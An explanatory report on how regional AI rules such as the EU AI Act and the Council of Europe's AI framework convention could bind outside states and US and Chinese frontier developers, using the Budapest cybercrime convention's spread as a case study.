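# How regional AI rules spread to outside states and frontier developers

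## What are regional AI rules, and whom would they have to reach?

A regional AI rule is a law, treaty or guideline on artificial intelligence that comes from a body with members in only one part of the world. The best-known ones come from the European Union (EU), the Council of Europe, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the African Union. Their legal force varies a great deal. A company can face a fine for breaking an EU regulation, but ASEAN's guide on AI is voluntary.

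Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Nearly all of them are based in the United States or China, and neither country belongs to any of the four bodies. To change how these companies train and release their models, a regional rule has to reach beyond its region, and the ways it can do so depend a good deal on the kind of body that made it.

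### Two European bodies with similar names

The EU is a union of 27 states that have handed part of their lawmaking to common institutions. Its strongest legal tool is the regulation, which binds in its entirety and applies directly in the member states, according to *European Union regulations*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site. National parliaments don't have to pass a law first, and a person can rely on the regulation before a national court. A few states have opt-outs from some regulations. A directive only sets a goal that each country must achieve, as the European Union's *Types of legislation* explains. The AI Act, which EU lawmakers adopted in 2024, is a regulation, so its duties apply directly to the companies it covers, without national laws to impose them.

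The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and older. Ten states founded it in 1949, and it now has 46 members, including every EU member state. It is based in Strasbourg and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that oversees it. It is easily confused with the *European Council*, the EU institution that sets the union's political direction, and has a web page on the subject called *Do not get confused*.

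The Council of Europe drafts treaties, usually called conventions, but cannot legislate. Member states negotiate a text, the Committee of Ministers (the organisation's decision-making body) adopts it and opens it for signature, and each state then decides whether to join. According to the Council of Europe's *About Treaties*, conventions "owe their legal existence to the consent" of the states that sign and ratify them. A state signs to show that it intends to join, and agrees to be bound when it later ratifies. According to a booklet from the Council of Europe's Treaty Office, states face no deadline for either step, so a government can sign and then wait years to ratify. The treaty usually enters into force for a state three months after that state ratifies it, and the state has no legal duty to carry it out before then.

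States outside Europe can also join most of these conventions. A non-member that helped negotiate a treaty may be able to sign it. Others can accede, which means joining in one step without signing first. They need an invitation from the Committee of Ministers and, according to the Council of Europe's *Participation of Non-member States*, generally the unanimous agreement of the states already in the treaty. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is open to states outside Europe.

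Suppose an EU regulation and a Council of Europe convention both said that "developers must test their models for serious risks". From the day the regulation applied, it would require a developer in Paris to test. The convention would bind France, and would normally affect the developer only after France had ratified it and made or changed its own law. Courts in some countries apply certain treaty provisions directly, but a provision that tells governments to take measures gives a judge little to enforce against a company.

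Nineteen Council of Europe member states are outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, which is home to a leading AI laboratory.

### Regional texts that bind nobody

ASEAN (2024) published its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* for organisations in Southeast Asia that build or use AI commercially. It contains seven principles, such as transparency and fairness, and a template for assessing risks. Adoption is voluntary, and the guide "does not replace or supersede any existing or upcoming laws". This first edition covers what ASEAN calls traditional AI. ASEAN (2025) then published an expanded guide for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. It is also voluntary, according to *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (Juwita, 2025) in *The Jakarta Post*. The expanded guide lists frontier and systemic risks under the heading "for Future Consideration",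 so ASEAN has largely put off addressing the dangers of the most capable models.

The legal scholar Han-Wei Liu calls the guides a "voluntary normative floor" in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN*, 2026). Governments in the region have built on it in quite different ways. Vietnam, for instance, has a comprehensive AI statute, while Singapore relies on soft guidance and its existing laws.

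On November 14, 2026, ASEAN's member states signed a Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila. Ariffin (2026), in *ASEAN members sign digital economic framework agreement*, described it for CNA as the first legally binding pact of its kind to cover the whole region, so it is no longer quite right to say that ASEAN binds nobody. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, reported that it sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI, and that ASEAN wants it to start in early 2027, with countries moving at different speeds. However, this is a pact between governments on digital trade, and none of the leading frontier developers is based in Southeast Asia. ASEAN's two AI guides remain voluntary.

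In Africa the main text is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The union's Executive Council, which represents 55 countries, adopted it in Accra in July 2024. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, describe it as a guiding light for countries that are writing national AI rules. Its fifteen areas of action range from data and skills to technical standards for safety. The strategy "calls upon" member states to write national strategies and to develop regulatory instruments for the safety problems of advanced AI, but it does not oblige them to do so. It also calls upon the union's Commission to hold a yearly conference on AI safety and security.

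### Where the frontier models are built

In late 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all based in the United States. xAI and Meta are also American. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In data through December 2025, every model at the top of the index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months.

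Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, gives a broader count. It uses Epoch AI's list of "notable" models, which staff pick by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. The United States released 50 notable models in 2025, China 30, South Korea 5, and France and the United Kingdom one each. Notable models are not necessarily frontier models, so the figures in the table below are better evidence of who is building models, and how many, than of who leads.

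| Developer | Home | Notable models in 2025 | Is the home state in the EU or the Council of Europe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 19 | Neither |
| Google, with Google DeepMind | United States; laboratory headquarters in London | 12 | United States: neither. United Kingdom: Council of Europe only |
| Anthropic | United States | 7 | Neither |
| xAI | United States | 5 | Neither |
| Meta | United States | 3 | Neither |
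| Alibaba | China | 11 | Neither |
| DeepSeek | China | 4 | Neither |
| Moonshot | China | 3 | Neither |
| Z.ai | China | 3 | Neither |
| Mistral | France | Not among the 20 organisations listed | Both |

Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one country because its headquarters are in London and its parent company is in California. Epoch AI's data list its Gemini models under both the United Kingdom and the United States, although the group's summary treats the whole frontier as American. The classification matters because Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on the index in late 2025, against about 152 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In a separate count of large-scale models, which ends around September 2025, Epoch AI credits the United Kingdom with 42, almost as many as the 45 from the entire EU. The European country with a top laboratory on its own soil is therefore Britain, which has left the EU. A Council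 of Europe treaty could bind Britain, but an EU regulation reaches Google DeepMind only through what Google sells in the EU, as it would any other foreign supplier.

Mistral, in Paris, is the EU's best-known developer, but whether it belongs at the frontier is debatable. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, scored about 147. Mistral's model was roughly level with an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests the company was about half a year behind. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) summarizes the views of more than 100 experts, who judged that frontier development happens largely outside the EU. They thought Europe still had substantial leverage, partly because of its market size and regulatory strength.

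Computing power is distributed similarly. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (updated November 2026), 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A government can send inspectors to a data center in its own territory or cut off its electricity, but European authorities can do neither in Tennessee.

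### What "binding" can mean

The word "regional" covers several situations, which phone charges can illustrate. When a Spanish customer uses a phone in Italy, the operator cannot add a roaming charge. EU lawmakers banned those charges by regulation, and when the regulation expired in 2022, they passed a new one for another ten years.

For the Spanish operator this is **law at home**. Spanish regulators can penalise the operator and Spanish courts can order it to pay customers back, because its offices, staff and bank accounts are within their reach. An American frontier developer is in the same position under American federal and state law, and a Chinese developer under Chinese law. Law at home binds a company most securely, because the company would have to move to escape it, rather than just give up one foreign market.

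If an American phone company starts selling contracts in Spain, the ban covers those contracts too, so the company is bound by foreign law. European regulators can fine it or stop its sales, but what they can do in practice depends on how much the company has in Europe and how much it wants European customers, since it can always leave. The AI Act also has extraterritorial scope, meaning it applies to some companies established outside the EU. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises those that provide general-purpose models.

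The same American company might also drop roaming charges for its customers in Texas, perhaps because a single price list is simpler to run. That would be **voluntary**, since no regulator could demand it and the company could bring the charges back the next month. Many safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks a developer tests its models for and what it does when it finds them, also began as voluntary documents. If a developer weakens a framework that no law requires, customers, journalists and its own staff can object, and they may embarrass it into reversing the change, but they have no legal right to the old version.

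Finally, suppose Spain and Morocco agreed to end roaming charges between them. The **treaty would bind the two governments** but ordinarily not phone companies. If Morocco did nothing, Spain could complain or use whatever procedure the treaty provided, but travellers would still pay the charges in the meantime. Some treaties come with a court, such as the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the states concerned. Many others rely on reports, meetings and pressure from the other parties. A treaty creates duties for a frontier developer once the developer's government turns it into domestic law.

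A single text can reach developers in more than one of these ways. The AI Act is domestic law for Mistral and foreign law for OpenAI. If OpenAI applied the Act's requirements to a model it sold only in America, it would do so voluntarily.

### The channels

Writers often call all of Europe's influence abroad the Brussels effect. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford in dividing it into a *de jure* form, where other jurisdictions use EU law as a template, and a *de facto* form, where companies apply EU standards everywhere because the European market is so large. In the article *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf finds this division too loose and separates four routes: EU law that applies directly to foreign companies, imitation by foreign legislatures, adoption by companies, and the inclusion of EU standards in international agreements. Greenleaf's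 list omits trade conditions, which make access to a market or a lower tariff depend on meeting a requirement.

The table lists four channels through which a regional rule can spread beyond its region. The second depends on EU law applying directly to foreign sellers, because a company has to meet the rules in Europe before it has any reason to extend them elsewhere.

| Channel | What happens | Who is bound at the end |
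|---|---|---|
| Accession | A state outside the region joins the treaty | That state's government |
| Company adoption | A company that follows a large market's rules there applies them in other countries too | Nobody outside that market; the company can stop |
| Copying by legislatures | Another country or state enacts a similar law | Companies that fall under the new law |
| Trade conditions | A state or company must meet a requirement to sell into a market, buy from it or keep a lower tariff | Whoever wants the trade, for as long as they want it |

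Trade conditions can also work in the opposite direction, when a trading partner demands that a region soften its rules.

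## How did the Budapest Convention gain members outside Europe?

The Council of Europe opened the Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, for signature in Budapest on November 23, 2001. By October 2026, 84 states had joined it, and 39 of them, including the United States, Japan, Brazil and Tonga, were not members of the Council of Europe.

A government that joins must criminalize acts such as breaking into computers, interfering with data and computer fraud. It must also give its police powers to secure electronic evidence, and must help the police of other parties get it. According to the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), a leaflet for prospective members, the evidence rules cover any crime. They apply, for instance, when a murder suspect's messages sit on a server abroad. Like other conventions, it binds governments, so it reaches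 hackers or internet companies only through national law.

### A slow start

The Council of Europe decided to negotiate the treaty in 1997, according to the timeline in its *Milestones*. A committee of experts spent several years drafting it in private, which drew complaints from the American privacy group EPIC, and released the final text in June 2001. Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States took part in the drafting, so they could sign and ratify the treaty as member states do. In his letter sending the convention to the Senate, published in *Senate Treaty Document 108-11*, President George W. Bush wrote that the United States had "participated actively" in drafting it as an observer at the Council of Europe.

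Thirty-four countries signed the convention at the ceremony in Budapest, but more than two years later EPIC counted only six ratifications, from Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania. The convention entered into force on July 1, 2004, and through 2005 only smaller European states belonged to it. In 2006 the United States became the first party from outside the Council of Europe, and no other outside state joined until after 2010.

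| Period | States outside the Council of Europe that joined | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | None | 0 |
| 2006–2010 | United States | 1 |
| 2011–2015 | Australia, Canada, Dominican Republic, Japan, Mauritius, Panama, Sri Lanka | 7 |
| 2016–2021 | Argentina, Cabo Verde, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ghana, Israel, Morocco, Paraguay, Peru, Philippines, Senegal, Tonga | 13 |
| 2022–October 2026 | Benin, Brazil, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Ecuador, Fiji, Grenada, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, New Zealand, Nigeria, Papua New Guinea, Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Seychelles, Sierra Leone, Tunisia, Vanuatu | 18 |

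The Council of Europe counted 82 parties to the convention in July 2026: 45 of its 46 members and 37 other states. Ireland, the remaining member, has signed but not ratified. The *Convention on Cybercrime* page of the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists two accessions since July, by Seychelles on September 17 and Kazakhstan on October 14, 2026. The treaty takes effect for them in January and February 2027.

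Almost half of the convention's 39 parties outside Europe joined in the last five years of its 25-year history. Only three of the 39, the United States, Canada and Japan, had helped write the text, and the other 36 acceded after it was finished. South Africa also helped write it and signed it, but has never ratified it.

### How a state accedes

The Council of Europe expects a government that wants to join the Budapest Convention to have at least a draft law showing that it already meets the convention's requirements or is likely to. The foreign minister or another authorised representative then writes to the Council's Secretary General to express interest.

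Next, the Council of Europe consults the existing parties. Article 37 of its *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) applies the usual rule of unanimous consent, so Japan and Tonga have the same veto as France. If no party objects and the Committee of Ministers agrees, the state receives an invitation.

Invitations to join the convention expire, and New Zealand's and Kazakhstan's each ran for five years. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), a slide deck that the treaty's committee used in June 2026, gives expiry dates for nearly all of the 13 invitations then open. South Korea has until February 2028 and Malaysia until September 2030. Trinidad and Tobago's invitation ran only to October 2026, and the Dutch database showed no accession by October 22.

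During that time the state changes its laws as needed and gets its parliament's approval. It then deposits an instrument of accession, the formal document of consent, with the Council of Europe. The treaty takes effect for the state after the usual wait of a little over three months.

### New Zealand, from invitation to entry into force

New Zealand took nearly all of its five years, though it was willing and well prepared. In 2011 its Ministry of Justice noted that the country's legal arrangements already matched many of the convention's provisions, according to Transparency International New Zealand's *Make haste slowly*. In a 2015 plan on cybercrime, the government repeated its intention to join, but it still did not apply.

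New Zealand's foreign minister wrote to the Council of Europe in 2020, according to Scoop's *New Zealand To Join The Council Of Europe Convention On Cybercrime*. The invitation to join arrived that September. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade says the government announced on February 18, 2021 that it had decided to accede, and links the decision to a recommendation by the Royal Commission of Inquiry into the Christchurch terror attack. The government did not introduce a bill until October 2024.

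That bill dealt mostly with evidence. According to a New Zealand Parliament paper on the bill, it created "preservation directions", which let the authorities have documents kept if they may be evidence of an offence. It also let police use production orders and surveillance warrants in response to foreign requests, and it brought the country's computer offences into line with the convention. The bill received royal assent on July 30, 2025, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice. New Zealand deposited its instrument on August 28, within weeks of the invitation's expiry. The treaty took effect there on December 1, 2025, more than five years after the invitation.

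Even then, New Zealand did not accept the whole text. It reserved the right not to offer warrants for intercepting traffic data (records of who communicated with whom and when, but not what they said) for offences that carry less than seven years in prison. It also excluded Tokelau, a Pacific territory it administers.

Other states have moved faster. Kazakhstan was invited in April 2023, and its parliament passed the ratification bill on September 30, 2026, according to *По цифровому следу* ("On the digital trail"; Тастанова, 2026), a report from Kazakhstan. Seychelles probably took little more than a year, if its invitation, valid until June 2030, also ran for five years.

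### What the outside states wanted

The main attraction for states outside Europe was help with criminal cases. Suppose a detective in Ghana is investigating a fraud and the records are on a server in Ohio. Without a treaty, the request may move slowly between ministries while the server's owner routinely deletes old records. Ghana and the United States are both parties to the convention, so each must run a 24-hour contact point, and the detective can ask for the records to be preserved until the formal request goes through. The Council of Europe also reports "indications" that private companies cooperate more readily with police from member states, because those states must have a legal framework with safeguards. The evidence for this is thin, and it comes from a leaflet that also says joining has no disadvantages.

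Parties also get a seat on the Cybercrime Convention Committee, which assesses how well each state carries out the treaty, publishes guidance notes on how to interpret it, and prepares new instruments. A state invited to join the treaty can attend as an observer before it has changed any law. New Zealand sat in on the negotiations for a second protocol this way, according to the Council of Europe.

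Money and training may also have drawn states in. The Council of Europe opened a cybercrime office in Bucharest in 2014 to train officials and help governments write laws, and a state that asks to accede may become a priority country for that help. Of the 39 outside parties, 31 joined after 2015, and many of them are poorer states that would have found the legal work hard without help. The timing suggests that the training mattered, but demand for electronic evidence was growing over the same years, and the dates alone can't separate the two effects.

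The newest tools have had less effect so far. In May 2022, the Council of Europe opened for signature a second additional protocol that would let police send orders for subscriber information directly to service providers in another country. By June 2026, 52 states had signed it but only four (Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia) had ratified it, one short of the five needed for it to take effect. Outside states that joined the convention in recent years therefore got the older tools, with the prospect of better ones later.

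The text has also spread without accession, because any country can use it as a model law. By the end of 2025, about 85% of the world's states had drawn on the convention in their legislation, nearly twice the share that has joined, according to a Council of Europe survey described in CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. A state can copy the criminal offences without permission, but only members have the right to call on other parties for help.

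### How the United States joined

The United States signed the convention the day it opened for signature in 2001 but took almost five years to ratify it. President Bush sent it to the Senate on November 17, 2003. The Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing in June 2004 and approved the treaty by voice vote in July 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime*. The full Senate gave its consent on August 3, 2006, by a division vote, which does not record how each senator voted. The government deposited its ratification on September 29, and the treaty took effect for the United States on January 1, 2007, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

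Bush told the Senate that, with the reservations and declarations he proposed, the United States would not need implementing legislation to join. Under one of these, whose wording appears in a correction the Senate printed, the country accepted the chapter on criminal law and police powers only "in a manner consistent with its fundamental principles of federalism". The treaty would therefore not oblige the federal government to rewrite the criminal law of the fifty states. The administration also asked the Senate to record its understanding that the country would "rely on existing federal law" to meet its obligations under that chapter. In another declaration, the government kept an extra requirement in the American offence of illegal access, that the intruder must intend to obtain data.

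The drafters had also moved the most awkward subject out of the main treaty. A separate 2003 protocol requires states to criminalise racist and xenophobic material online, which would be hard to reconcile with American constitutional protection of speech. The United States has not signed it, and only 38 states had ratified or acceded to it by June 2026. Because the protocol is optional, the United States could accept the main treaty without it.

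The Budapest Convention is the strongest example of a European treaty reaching the United States, yet American law already did most of what it required, and the government opted out of much of the rest. The United States took on a duty to help foreign police and gained the right to ask for the same help, but ratification did not change the duties of American companies and citizens under domestic law.

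### The states that stayed out

Russia, China and India have never joined. Russia was a Council of Europe member until 2022 and took part in preparing the text, yet it was the only member that never signed. Alexander Seger, former executive secretary of the treaty's committee, maintains that Russian officials misread one article as an infringement of their country's sovereignty, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*, an explainer from the independent Russian news site Meduza. China is neither a party nor an observer, and has consistently backed Russia's efforts to replace the convention with a UN treaty, according to EU Cyber Direct, a research project on cyber diplomacy. India isn't among the invited states either.

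India, like other critics, objects that a small group of mostly European states wrote the text and the rest of the world can only accept or reject it. The objection is partly right, since a state that accedes today can make reservations to certain articles but can't reopen the text. The Council of Europe answers that new parties can help negotiate later agreements, which is how Chile, Colombia and Morocco came to be among the first signatories of the second protocol. The objection doesn't stop most governments, since 36 states acceded without having helped write the original. It seems to matter more to large states that expect to shape rules themselves.

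Russia proposed an alternative to the Budapest Convention, presenting a draft at a security forum in St. Petersburg in 2016. In December 2019, on Russia's initiative, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution to start drafting a global treaty. The General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and governments began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. The treaty is much closer to the Budapest Convention than Russia had wanted, with rules on hacking and fraud instead of "extremism" and "subversion". The Russian government now plans to ratify it with reservations.

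*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) counted 96 signatories to the UN convention on December 4, 2026, but only three of the 40 ratifications the treaty needs to take effect. The United States has not signed. India signed on September 25, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, and Australia, Britain, Canada and Germany have signed too, though they already belong to the Budapest Convention. The UN treaty already looks bigger than the Budapest Convention, but it doesn't yet bind anyone.

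Some governments already want to add to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal that would make it a crime to spread false information intentionally using AI. It could also make companies liable for supplying technical support, advertising or payment services that they knew, or should have known, were helping criminals. Russia's draft also covers criminal uses of AI and includes a catch-all for other harmful acts committed by computer. The EU wants evidence of a gap before any new offence is added, and Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged similar restraint. These proposals address what people do with AI and would not require developers to test models before releasing them.

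### What would carry over to AI

The Budapest Convention grew because it gave members' police forces contact points and a duty of mutual help that outsiders can't count on. AI safety rules work differently, since a state that never joins a treaty still benefits if developers elsewhere test their models more carefully. An AI treaty could create a more similar incentive to join by sharing test results and incident reports only among its parties. Smaller states might well join for that, but the United States and China would have less reason to, because the leading developers are on their territory and their governments can ask them for this information directly.

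However, the United States joined the Budapest Convention in 2006 even though its own companies' servers already held plenty of the evidence. American prosecutors also wanted foreign police to arrest hackers and preserve data abroad. The equivalent today would be the United States wanting other governments, above all China's, to restrain their AI developers. China has never joined the convention, and any one of the 84 parties could block a Chinese application because new members need unanimous consent.

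The ease of joining the Budapest Convention would be hard to reproduce in an AI convention that imposed new duties on developers. Most governments already wanted to punish hacking and fraud, and the United States had federal statutes on both before it signed. It has no comparable federal statute requiring developers to test frontier models for severe risks. The United States could join a loosely written AI convention on the basis of existing law, as it did with the Budapest Convention in 2006, but ratification would then give OpenAI and Anthropic no new duties. A stricter text would require Congress to pass a new law, against likely resistance from an industry with far more influence than computer criminals ever had.

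Another difficulty is how long the process takes. The Budapest Convention entered into force for the United States about ten years after the decision to negotiate it. New Zealand, which did not have to negotiate anything, still took about five years to go from invitation to membership. Computer fraud in 2007 was still recognisably the crime that the drafters had described in 1997, but a definition of a frontier model written ten years ago would be useless now.

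## What does the Council of Europe's AI convention bind states to, and who has joined?

The Council of Europe's AI treaty, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, covers any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, from a housing office's software to a chatbot with a billion users. It has no definition of a frontier model that could become outdated. The organisation's ministers adopted the text on May 17, 2024, and the Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius on September 5.

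Negotiators from 57 countries worked on the convention, according to *UK signs first international legally binding treaty* (2024) from the IET, a British engineering institution. They came from the Council's 46 members and 11 other states, including the United States. By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it. It is not yet in force.

### What a government takes on

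Under most of the convention's main duties, each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" to serve one of seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Some principles bind governments much more firmly than others. A government must "ensure" accountability for harm, but on reliability it need only take measures "as appropriate". On safe innovation, the convention only calls on governments to allow supervised environments for testing new systems.

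The convention also covers remedies. For example, if AI software in a housing office rejects a tenant's application and the decision seriously affects the tenant's rights, the government must ensure that the office documents the system, that the tenant can learn enough to contest the decision, and that an authority will hear a complaint. The government must also try to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system.

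Article 16, on managing risk, comes closest to what frontier developers do under their safety frameworks. It requires governments to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must cover a system's whole life and include monitoring and documentation. They must also "require, where appropriate, testing" before a system's first use and after significant changes. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a non-binding guide to interpreting the text, mentions giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. Each government must also consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, but it decides for itself which uses warrant this.

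A government could read Article 16 as covering the dangers that frontier developers test for, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon threatens the right to life. But the convention does not mention biological weapons or loss of human control over AI, and it has no training-compute threshold like the AI Act's to single out the most capable models.

Governments can use HUDERIA, a voluntary method that the Council of Europe developed with the Alan Turing Institute in London, to help with the assessments. Thirty countries took part in a training session on it in June 2025, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study of the treaty that draws on interviews.

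**The convention has no fines and no court of its own.** Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each government must report to a Conference of the Parties, where all the members meet, on what it has done to carry out the treaty. The conference can make non-binding recommendations. Members that disagree about the treaty must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means. Each government must also have at least one independent domestic body to oversee compliance.

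Some of the convention can be enforced indirectly in Europe. Hoxtell points out that national judges, and indirectly the European Court of Human Rights, could use it as a benchmark when they apply existing rights to AI. But that court has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada or Japan.

Many governments could join without changing much. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters did not intend to create new human rights obligations, and a government may rely on laws it already has. Even guidance without legal force can count as a "measure" under the convention.

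The convention also does little to reward membership. Under Article 25, members exchange information "as appropriate" about the effects of AI, including risks that emerge in research or in companies. But the same article encourages them to include non-members, so a state may learn a good deal without joining.

### The choice over private companies

Article 3 requires a government to apply the whole convention to its own agencies and to companies that act on their behalf, such as a contractor that screens visa applications. For all other companies, the government must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's principles and duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the convention, and it can amend the declaration at any time.

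The other measures need not include a new law. The Council of Europe's explanatory report accepts voluntary measures, so a government could rely on company pledges. It would still have a legal duty to deal with the risks, and other members could ask at the conference whether the pledges were enough. But a developer that broke its pledge would not have broken the treaty or any law passed to implement it.

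By late October 2026 only three signatories had filed declarations, according to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's page on the treaty:

- Norway declared that it "shall apply the principles and obligations" of the convention to the activities of private actors.
- Ukraine declared that it "shall take other appropriate measures", and named none.
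- The EU declared that it will apply the principles and obligations to companies "through the implementation of" the AI Act. Its declaration covers companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU.

Norway has committed to the most, because its government will need rules that hold companies to everything in the treaty's main chapters. Ukraine could rely on voluntary codes for companies. For a company such as OpenAI, the EU's declaration adds little to the AI Act, which applies whether or not the treaty takes effect.

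The choice in Article 3 exists largely because of the United States. According to Hoxtell, American negotiators said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only for the public sector and its contractors. Congress had not passed a law on private AI, and the Biden administration could promise only what existing law and executive orders allowed. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and let governments exempt themselves. It lost that argument but won the requirement that each government declare its approach.

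Hoxtell calls the result an opt-in and in places describes private companies as excluded. That is slightly too strong, because a government that doesn't opt in still has to address the risks that companies create, though the difference may be small in practice.

### What the treaty leaves out

A government need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law. The exemption applies to activities rather than organisations, so if a developer sells the same model to an intelligence agency and a hospital, the agency's security work is exempt but the hospital's use is covered. National defence is entirely outside the convention's scope, and the Council of Europe's founding statute also excludes it.

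The United States had wanted the treaty to cover national security. Its officials argued that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, would then have to accept limits on their security services to join, according to Hoxtell. But EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty, so each side removed something the other had wanted covered.

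The exclusion for research and development matters most to frontier developers. The convention does not apply to research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so training a model and testing it in a laboratory would normally fall outside it. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, a released model should in principle comply with the convention, including in how the developer designed and built it.

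The convention is less clear about a powerful model that its developer uses internally for months before release. It does not define "made available for use", so one government could count the company's own staff as users while another treated the whole period as research. The text offers little help to a government worried about what an AI agent might do inside a laboratory. Civil society groups had pressed for clear duties from the earliest stages of research, but governments generally resisted, fearing that such rules would stifle innovation.

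### Signatures and ratifications

The table shows the position in late October 2026, from the Treaty Database. There appear to have been no further ratifications by early December.

| Signatories | Number | Ratifications |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 15 | 0 |
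| States outside the Council of Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | 5 | 0 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 |

The EU signed for all 27 of its member states, so none has signed in its own name. A Council of Europe leaflet lists "all G7 members" among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have signed.

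The EU took 20 months to ratify the convention after signing it, even though the AI Act already met the treaty's requirements. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified the convention on May 15, 2026, at a meeting of the Council of Europe's ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

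The convention enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is a signatory but not a member of the Council of Europe. The treaty therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if all four arrived before the end of December 2026, it could not take effect before April 1, 2027.

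As long as EU states leave the treaty to the EU, the three ratifications will have to come from the 15 members in the table. San Marino's would count as much as Britain's, so the threshold is not high, and Hoxtell expects the treaty to reach it. Switzerland may be among the first to ratify. Speakers at an anniversary conference in Zurich in September 2026 were due to discuss its path to ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Still, the Budapest Convention had the five ratifications it needed within 28 months of opening for signature, and the AI convention will have been open that long in January 2027.

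### How states outside Europe can join

The 11 outside states that helped draft the convention can sign it. Israel and the United States signed on the first day, Canada and Japan on February 11, 2025, and Uruguay on September 2, 2025. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not signed.

Every other state outside the Council of Europe, including China, needs an invitation to join and the consent of every existing party, as with the Budapest Convention. The Committee of Ministers can't invite anyone until the treaty is in force. Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and South Korea had shown interest in becoming observers by late 2025. None can accede yet.

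For Japan, Canada, Israel and Uruguay, the main advantage of ratifying soon would be influence over the conference's rules of procedure. The parties must adopt these rules by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so the first members will decide how thorough the reports have to be. Members from outside the Council of Europe also have to help pay for the conference.

None of the four has yet declared how it would deal with companies. Japan and Canada took the American side on that question in the negotiations, so they may well prefer wording like Ukraine's. No leading frontier developer is based in any of the four, so the treaty would do little to bind those companies at home even if all four joined. Even without the treaty, the four could pass laws for foreign developers that sell to their citizens.

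### What it would take to bind the United States

Under the US Constitution, the president submits a treaty to the Senate and can ratify it only if two thirds of the senators present vote for it (67 if all 100 attend). The Biden administration signed the AI convention in September 2024 and left office four months later. The Senate has never voted on the convention.

The Trump administration is very unlikely to ask for a vote, and Hoxtell judged ratification under it "highly unlikely". In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to impose central control and global governance on AI. The United States had not withdrawn its signature by late October 2026.

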